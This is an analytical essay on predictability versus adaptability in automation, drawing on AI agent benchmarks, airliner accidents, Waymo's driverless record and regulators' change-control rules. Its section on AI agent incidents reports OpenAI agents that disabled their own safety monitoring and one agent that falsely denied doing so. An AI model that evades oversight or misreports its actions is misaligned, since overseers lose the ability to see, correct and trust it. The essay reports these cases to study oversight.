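An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be much less dependable than it sounds. If each run has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If an agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is also 90 per cent, but it will succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of tasks. Users can learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but they can't learn to avoid the first agent's random failures.

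Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference by running every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the agent with random failures scores 0.64 and the one that always fails the same task scores 1.

The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability, which included robustness and how well the models judged their own success, rose only a little. Models often failed on a task they had solved in another run. They tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so a user who knew which actions to expect from an agent might still not know when it would take them.

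Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The consistency score may also be part of the reason, since a model that always fails a task scores 1. If the model improves and solves the task half the time, its score drops to 0, even though it has become more useful. Its results do become harder for users to predict.

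The results varied even though the researchers had turned off random word choice in every model that allowed it. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences that result can lead to a different word and a different plan. Users can't see the server load that can trigger these changes.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability across repeated runs of the same prompt from stability when irrelevant details of the prompt change. An agent could give one answer all five times it is asked to "cancel my subscription" and another all five times it is asked to "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still had trouble with such rewording, although the newest generally did somewhat better. The same agents had coped with renamed fields and failing tools, so a small change in a user's wording could do more harm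 than a technical fault.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, to see whether agents could flag their own likely failures. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rates better than older models' ratings did. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always reports 80 per cent confidence gives no hint about which tasks went wrong. On the web-browsing questions, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An office that relied on such ratings to decide what people should check would miss many errors.

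The strongest models of late 2026 still score lower on consistency than on average accuracy, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a family counted only if the model was right on every try at every variant. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at best and what it did every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

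The best models' errors clustered in certain families of questions. Each family had four variants, and each variant was tried four times, making 16 answers. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in only 61 per cent of families, but the actual figure was 85.8 per cent. Questions about pictures accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text. Some of the unreliability is therefore predictable, and a user who knows this can check the model's work on images more carefully.

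Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the scores overstate how often the best models fail on easy questions in general. The tested models also answered in a single step without tools, while an agent has many more chances to go wrong during a long task.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on longer work. Seven models attempted about 100 software engineering tasks five times each. The paper reports that only 26 of the 699 model-task pairs earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned no credit on any run. Some of the rest may also have been consistent, because the test gives partial credit and a model could earn the same partial score each time. On the hardest task, every model averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 per cent.

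The scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 on six. A programmer who has spent months learning where one model fails cannot assume that the other fails in the same places. Switching models could therefore raise the average score and still surprise the programmer more often for a while.

### Reading a model's internals

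Testing an agent shows how often it fails under the tested conditions. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, which might let them foresee failures that no test has yet produced.

Zhao and colleagues included an analysis of this kind in their study of notes from harmless tasks. A language model uses attention weights to set how much each word in its prompt influences each word it writes. The researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the output depended on it, then averaged the results for each of three parts of the prompt: the general instructions, the saved notes and the task. They concluded that information from the notes was driving the unsafe behaviour.

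This method explains an action after the agent has chosen it, because the calculation needs the words the model wrote. Running it earlier would require a guess at those words. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside users of Claude or GPT do not have. The comparison with extra instructions of equal length is stronger evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed the notes and observed the effect. That comparison required no access to the model's internals.

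Researchers testing whether internal measurements improve prediction would have to use them to forecast an agent's next action and record the forecast before the agent acts. They would then compare its accuracy with that of forecasts by people who had seen only the agent's instructions, notes and past behaviour. If the agent keeps adding to its memory, they would also have to repeat the comparison as its notes build up, because a measurement that gave good warnings in the first week might not reflect what the agent had learned by the tenth.

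## The record of aircraft, driverless cars and AI agents in use

Records of systems in use cover conditions that researchers didn't choose, sometimes over hundreds of millions of miles, while tests can rarely run long enough to catch rare failures. But these records have no control group, such as a second plane with fixed automation flying through the same storm. They also often lack a count of the times when nothing went wrong, so readers can't tell whether ten incident reports come from a thousand flights or ten million.

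### Automation surprises on airliners

Nadine Sarter and David Woods did the best-known field studies of automation surprise. They talked to pilots, instructors and training managers, surveyed crews, studied incidents and watched crews in flight simulators.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces each automation surprise to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set to do and what it will actually do. This gap can arise when a pilot enters the wrong instruction, or when the automation changes mode on its own because of an earlier input, a sensor reading or its internal logic.

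Crews usually noticed the gap when the plane flew past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from their displays. By then they sometimes had little time to recover. The main flight display showed the active mode as a short label, but one pilot complained that pilots could miss a change "unless you stare at it".

Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when the automation acted without a new instruction, the crew did not fully understand it, and the displays gave little sign of what it would do next. Adaptive automation often acts without a new instruction, but manufacturers can improve the displays and airlines can improve training while keeping the automation adaptive. Managers told the researchers that training at the time covered a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

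Like the X-15's controller, an airliner's autopilot can hide a problem by compensating for it, such as ice building up on one wing. The crew may then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Woods and Sarter recommended warnings that gradually intensify as the automation approaches its limits, because designers often set a single alarm to sound too early or too late.

Most of these breakdowns did no harm because crews caught them. Some pilots and airlines avoided trouble by not using certain functions, but lost whatever benefit those functions offered. Woods and Sarter did not calculate how often surprises happened per flight or compare accident rates with those of simpler aircraft. Their studies are good evidence of how automation confuses trained crews, but cannot show whether it made flying more dangerous overall.

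### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like the previous 737 when its nose was high. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was adaptive automation with an event trigger and a fixed rule.

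On 29 October 2018, an angle of attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, reconstruct the flight from the crew's point of view. As the plane left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The instruments on the two sides of the cockpit then showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew retracted the flaps, not knowing that this armed MCAS.

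MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain corrected it each time with a thumb switch. After 21 activations, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning these corrections. The first officer did not correct enough, and the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

If one of the MAX's other automatic systems pushed the nose down by mistake, the pilot could stop the tail's electric motor by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped the other systems but not MCAS, and the pilot might not know which system was moving the nose. Barshi and colleagues point out that a designer could predict this behaviour completely, but a pilot could not. MCAS was a hidden trigger, like the heart-rate rule in the autopilot example.

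Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), criticised Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor. The missing guidance made an accident more likely but not inevitable. The committee found that another crew, who also did not know about MCAS, had met the same fault in the same plane the day before, switched off the electric motor and landed safely.

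Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second accident. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. According to Barshi and colleagues, that crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed how to disable it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with its adaptive function, MCAS, still installed but more limited. The new version compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots also had to train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

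### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off when the speed readings stopped agreeing. The flight computers also changed their control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. The new law lacked the normal law's protection, which prevents a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall.

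The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and stalled. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

Unlike Boeing with MCAS, Airbus had not hidden this change. The display showed a message about it, which the other pilot read aloud. But the crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

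The stall warning probably added to the confusion. The computers ignored the angle of attack when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the plane was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

| Factor | Lion Air 610 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down | Automation returned control to the pilots and dropped its stall protection |
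| Sensor data | False angle of attack for the whole flight | False speeds for about a minute |
| Disclosure | Manuals gave no guidance on MCAS | Display reported the new control law but not the disagreement between speeds |
| Training | None on MCAS | None on hand flying at high altitude with unreliable speeds |

Adaptation did more direct harm on the Lion Air flight than on the Air France flight. Without MCAS, the bad sensor would still have made the control column shake and the instruments disagree, but nothing would have kept pushing the nose down. On the Air France flight, the change of control law removed a safeguard, and the pilot's own commands then caused the stall.

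Airbus also had a reason to remove that safeguard. Computers that keep protecting a plane while using false data may move the controls wrongly, as MCAS later did. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and none had ended in an accident. The change of control law was therefore survivable, but it gave the crew a harder task while their speed readings were unreliable.

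### Waymo's crash rates on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars do not adapt in the same way as the F-15's controller, because engineers change the cars' behaviour through software releases. But a car can request advice from a remote worker when it meets a confusing situation, which changes the division of work between person and machine. The cars also have a very wide range of responses, and their record shows what can happen as such a system enters new conditions.

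In November 2026, Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Five of them had freeway service until that month. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. These places get little snow, so the figures say almost nothing about winter driving. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. The rates per million miles are:

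| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. It does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable one.

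Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports that US law requires, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

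Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and does not adjust for the time of day. The comparison would be less favorable to Waymo if it included only alert, sober drivers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, also found fewer crashes. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. They began with 1,692 crash reports about automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. After removing duplicates and cases such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, they had 736 crashes. They read the description of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

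Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The judgement was subjective, but three researchers assessed each case. If no two of them agreed, they discussed the case until all three did.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two figures for the city cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also compares its cars with people driving in the same busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues used the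 whole urban area, where many streets are quieter.

Waymo's advantage on surface streets has held as its service has grown. The company reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and the same at 271 million. The difference between its March 2026 and June totals suggests about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. Some of the new miles may have been on easier streets, since the human rate used for comparison also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77.

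The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, so a count of crashes without the miles driven would be misleading.

Crash records also hint at whether other drivers can predict what the cars will do. If Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly, other drivers should rear-end them more. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, so the cars cannot be wildly unpredictable. But the reduction was larger, at 91 per cent, for crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. The difference may mean that some drivers still misjudge the cars, or only that a car can do little about an inattentive driver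 behind it.

These comparisons show that automation with a very wide range of responses can be far safer than the average driver in ordinary city traffic. They don't show that adaptive automation is better than fixed automation, because they compare automation only with human drivers.

### Construction zones, school buses and floods

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Its engineers knew that freeways would bring new problems. At the launch, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

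Five months later, Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

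Waymo stopped freeway driving again and rewrote the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other cities too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual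 traffic control* reports that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November and was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem, even though workers could have been in the cars' path. Without a public figure for Waymo's freeway mileage, the 16 reported entries cannot be converted into a rate, and there is no matching rate for human drivers who enter closed zones. The evidence therefore does not show that Waymo is more dangerous than people on freeways. However, the first software fix was not enough, and good results on city streets did not guarantee reliable behaviour elsewhere.

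The school bus failures began with an update to software already in service. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

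The feature had been present before without causing this behaviour, so someone who had learned how the old software treated school buses would have wrongly predicted how the new version would behave. That supports the critics, although Waymo's engineers made the change, not the cars themselves. The failure was also foreseeable in practice, because stopping for a school bus is a familiar legal duty that engineers can test in simulation with every release.

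Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after that month. The regulator opened a review of the fix in November 2026. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The system had detected that it needed help, but handing the question to a person made the car's behaviour worse.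 Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus.

Waymo dealt with flooding by limiting the conditions in which its cars could drive. In April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from such roads while it worked on a permanent fix. This is what Autor called environmental control. The measures didn't fully solve the problem. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets.

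A fleet of cars running the same software can also fail together. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and three entered the same construction zone in November. Seven human drivers would probably not all misread the same cones. A failure rate that treats every mile as independent will therefore understate the chance of several failures at once. Shared software also has an advantage, because one good repair can improve thousands of cars within weeks.

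Waymo's record therefore supports a limited version of the defenders' claim. Reliability held as the company added miles and neighbourhoods on city streets, but not clearly when it added freeways. Most of the failures were of kinds that engineers could have listed in advance, such as those involving roadworks, school buses and floods. The details were harder to foresee because they came from conflicts between rules. By November 2026, however, the construction zone problem was already known.

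### Incidents with AI agents

Records of AI agents have an even larger gap than records of freeway driving. In October 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The list does not include the total number of tasks the agents had carried out.

If the agents had completed a million comparable tasks, 19 cases would be a rate of about one in 53,000. If they had completed a billion, the rate would be about one in 53 million. OpenAI may also have missed some cases or left out minor ones. If it had found and published only a tenth of all cases, the true number would be 190. The dates don't establish a trend either, because a fall in reported cases after June could be due to safer agents, fewer risky tasks or a delay in finding and publishing incidents.

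A list like this can still refute the claim that something never happens. It can also help researchers design tests, because one well-documented case shows a way an agent can fail. It cannot show that agents fail more often than scripts, or that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a company that publishes nothing, because the company that looks hardest for problems may end up with the longest list.

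Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are particularly relevant to predictability. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). People who ask an assistant to clear whatever is holding up a job do not usually mean that it may switch off the alarms, but they leave such limits unstated because they expect others to understand them.

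This is a risk of the short instructions that make delegation worthwhile. Miller's manager, who asked for a trip to Los Angeles, could assume that the assistant would not break into the airline's computers. An agent may have a wider range of possible actions than the person imagines. A badly written script also does harm, but it does not extend an instruction to a new kind of action during a task.

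OpenAI suggested that the agents may have been too persistent, without harmful intent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company had far more access to the agents than an ordinary user would, so its lack of an explanation supports the critics' claim that such systems can be hard to understand even after the event. One agent also falsely denied what it had done, so an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log that it cannot alter.

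An AI agent that disables monitoring makes its later actions less likely to appear in any report. By contrast, a Waymo that enters a construction zone is visible to workers, police and passengers, and a crash usually leaves damage. To estimate the agents' failure rate, a company would need to count all their tasks, prevent the agents from altering or disabling the monitoring, and have people examine a random sample of the tasks that seemed to go well.

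## What practitioners choose and what regulators allow

Companies that run automation pay for at least some of its failures, and regulators have to answer for what they approve. Their choices therefore show how people with something at stake weigh a wider range of reliable operation against predictability. This evidence is indirect, because the choices depend on what people believe about a system, and those beliefs may be wrong. A company may also be too willing to adopt a risky system if much of the harm falls on its customers. Regulators have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful device than for holding back a useful one.

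### How companies run AI agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey figures cover the 86 responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Some of these agents had more than a million daily users. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

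Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 per cent said at most ten, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. With so few answers, chance could shift the first figure by about 12 percentage points either way.

The interviewed teams kept runs short because the problems were complex, the agents' plans varied from run to run, and long runs took too much time. Shorter runs also have fewer steps that can go wrong, as do the shorter chains in the model by Demirer and colleagues.

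In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had also fixed the order of the agent's work. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. It decides how to do each step but can't skip or reorder steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect the real system.

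Of 31 respondents, 74 per cent relied on people to check results and 52 per cent used another AI model, with many using both. Two of the interviewed teams had an AI model score its confidence in each answer. They sent the low-scoring answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones to estimate how many of those were wrong.

Respondents' main difficulty was getting agents to work reliably. When they ranked their priorities, 38 per cent put technical performance first, compared with 17 per cent for compliance and 3 per cent for governance. Technical performance also covers robustness and the ability to serve more users, so probably fewer would have named reliability alone.

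Some teams kept old AI models running after better ones came out, because instructions and tests written for the old models stopped working with the new ones. These teams preferred a weaker model whose behaviour they knew, as critics of adaptive automation would advise.

However, one result in the survey favours the defenders. Among respondents who had considered alternatives for the same job, 83 per cent preferred their agent to ordinary software or human labour. But these respondents had already put an agent into use, so the figure leaves out companies that tried one and went back to a script. Pan and colleagues also found respondents largely through Berkeley events and professional networks, so the sample may not represent the industry.

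The runs may be short because companies value control enough to give up some of what an agent can do, as Pan and colleagues argue, or because the agents of 2025 could not do more without help. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. If the agents' ability was the limit, companies should now be allowing much longer runs, but if companies were keeping runs short to retain control, the number of steps should have risen less than the models' abilities.

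### A vendor's advice

Oracle's *Choose Between Predictable and Adaptive Automation* is a page of guidance for the company's customers. Oracle, which sells business software, advises them not to bother with adaptive automation if predictable automation, its name for the fixed kind, can do the job well. It offers eight questions and recommends the predictable kind if the answer to any of them is no:

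- Do requirements or inputs change often?
- Are inconsistent results acceptable?
- Is the process free of strict requirements, such as regulations or audits?
- Is relevant data available?
- Will customers and employees tolerate unexpected results?
- Are there resources for maintenance and monitoring?
- Does the use case apply to several scenarios?
- Are there staff to handle unexpected outcomes?

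Adaptive automation could widen the range of reliable operation for an office that receives invoices from hundreds of suppliers. But its accountants would be unlikely to accept inconsistent totals, so Oracle would recommend a script instead.

Oracle cites no data, and some of its reasoning is doubtful. The script in the experiment by Průcha and colleagues handled a form that kept changing, so frequent changes in the inputs do not always call for adaptive automation. Oracle also says that adaptive automation has the advantage of always completing a task, but warns that it may do so incorrectly, and for an office paying invoices, a wrong payment can be worse than a script that stops.

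Strict requirements would rule out adaptive automation in hospitals and aircraft. Regulators in those fields have been less restrictive than Oracle, at least in their written rules.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wants to retrain an AI model every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

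The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make to a device, a description of how it will develop, test and release each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The current version, dated August 2025, keeps these three parts. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

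In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose the original software catches 90 per cent of emergencies and gives ten false alarms per bed each day. The plan allows retraining on more data of the same kind. A new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and the maker must show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 87 per cent of emergencies. The plan also sets the test size at 1,600 emergencies that the software did not see in training.

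The retrained version gives seven false alarms a day and catches 1,424 of the 1,600 emergencies, or 89 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87.5 to 90.5 per cent, so it passes. The maker updates the label, tells the hospitals and releases the new version. If the test had included only 400 emergencies, the interval around the same 89 per cent would have been about 86 to 92 per cent, and the version would have failed.

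In the FDA's example, the maker compares each new version with the original software, not the previous version. This stops small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 3 percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower the share of emergencies caught from 90 to 75 per cent. The frozen teacher in the tests of AI that keeps learning similarly holds every update to a fixed starting point.

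If the retrained software can also predict some emergencies before they begin and the maker wants to advertise this, it has to apply again before selling the software for that purpose, because the plan did not include this use or a way to test it. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker has to apply again because it carries out a change that is in its plan but measures the results against a different standard from the one it had named.

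For transparency, the FDA also recommends that the label state that the device has such a plan, what has changed, how well the new version performs and how users will hear about later changes. A nurse could learn from the label that false alarms have fallen from ten a day to seven, but not which patients will no longer set off an alarm.

Makers have begun to use these plans. *Fibresolve*, an AI tool that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, was updated under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The maker also had to check that it did no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients, since performance can decline in one group even when the average is good.

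Fibresolve's model is locked, so it does not learn while doctors use it. Engineers retrain it, test it and release a new version. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what such updates can do. But it warns that these devices are more complex to assess, and does not promise to approve them.

### European rules and nuclear guidance

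The EU's AI Act uses the same idea. It requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the model whenever accuracy falls, or it might list the data, the tests and the pass marks. With the first definition, the provider would have far more freedom and users would know far less about what to expect.

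These rules don't yet fully apply to medical AI. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that a law adopted in July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. The EU's separate law on medical devices doesn't provide for predetermined change plans. The European Commission proposed adding them in December 2025, and lawmakers were still considering the proposal in late August 2026.

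Under current EU rules, an update may trigger a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues say the cost often leads makers to sell devices whose model never changes. This choice is therefore weak evidence that makers think fixed models work better. They may choose a fixed model only because a changing one would cost too much to approve, even if patients at a hospital gradually become less like those in the training data.

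European aviation guidance started with models that stay fixed in use. NASA slides from 2021 list "supervised, off-line learning" as the target of the first guidelines from EASA, the European aviation safety agency. Off-line learning means that engineers train the model before it enters service. In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI system needs evidence that it works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions its maker says it is for. EASA also asks for monitoring in service and configuration control, which tracks exactly which version is in use. It did not set out a separate rule for models that learn in flight. If an aircraft's model changed on every flight, the evidence for the approved version would soon not cover the version in use.

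In June 2026, EASA proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Engineers can train such a model in a simulator and freeze it before release, so the extension need not mean that systems learn in operation. EASA's formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI is not final either. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them.

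EASA is more open to automation that moves tasks between a person and a machine, and its 2024 guidance includes a category for AI that can do this in real time. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant designed with this guidance in mind. It switches between three modes according to the traffic, the controller's tasks and signs of the controller's mental state, and it uses short-term forecasts to act before a rush begins. In the first mode it only gives information. In the second it recommends an action and waits for approval, and in the third it acts and tells the controller, who can veto the action.

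The assistant may take on only non-critical tasks. Keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job in every mode. Veyrié and colleagues developed these limits partly through workshops with expert controllers. Their paper describes the design, which shows what controllers might accept. It does not cover the design's effect on performance, so it does not show whether the assistant makes controllers more reliable.

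Nuclear power has less guidance. In a 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins found that existing standards included adaptive automation as an option but had few guidelines for designing it in detail. The review is a research letter, and the Commission states in it that such letters are not regulatory guidance. A plant designer could therefore propose adaptive automation without knowing in much detail how the Commission would judge it.

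Labour costs give nuclear plant designers a strong reason to propose more automation, adaptive or not. According to a source that O'Hara and Higgins quote, labour makes up well over half of a plant's operating and maintenance costs. Designers of small modular reactors want to run them with fewer people, and the Commission has identified smaller staffs as a potential safety issue.

| Authority | What can change | Main condition | Position |
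|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Changes listed in an approved plan | The maker tests each one as the plan describes | In use |
| EU AI Act | Changes the provider defined in advance | They appear in the first assessment | Delayed to August 2028 for medical devices |
| EASA | Includes the division of tasks between person and AI | Evidence of safety within a declared domain | Rules proposed but not final |
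| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Adaptive automation is a recognised option | Few detailed guidelines | As of the 2020 review |

### What declared limits cost

Most of these arrangements let automation adapt within limits that people set beforehand. The limits can cover what the maker may change, where the system may operate, which tasks it may take over, or how many steps it may take. Like the limits on adaptive flight controllers, they make the system easier to predict but reduce what it can handle.

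Suppose hospitals that use the intensive care software adopt a new drug that changes how patients' heart rates behave before an emergency. The current version of the software then catches only 80 per cent of emergencies. The best remedy is to add an input showing which patients are taking the drug. The FDA allows a plan to include some new inputs, but this maker did not list any, so it has to apply again.

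In the meantime, the maker could retrain the software on the old kinds of data, as the plan allows. Suppose that raises the figure to 85 per cent. The new version would catch more emergencies than the one in use but miss the 87 per cent target, so the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker could have avoided this by planning to test both versions on the same recent patients, but it would have had to foresee, before the device went on sale, that conditions might get worse for every version.

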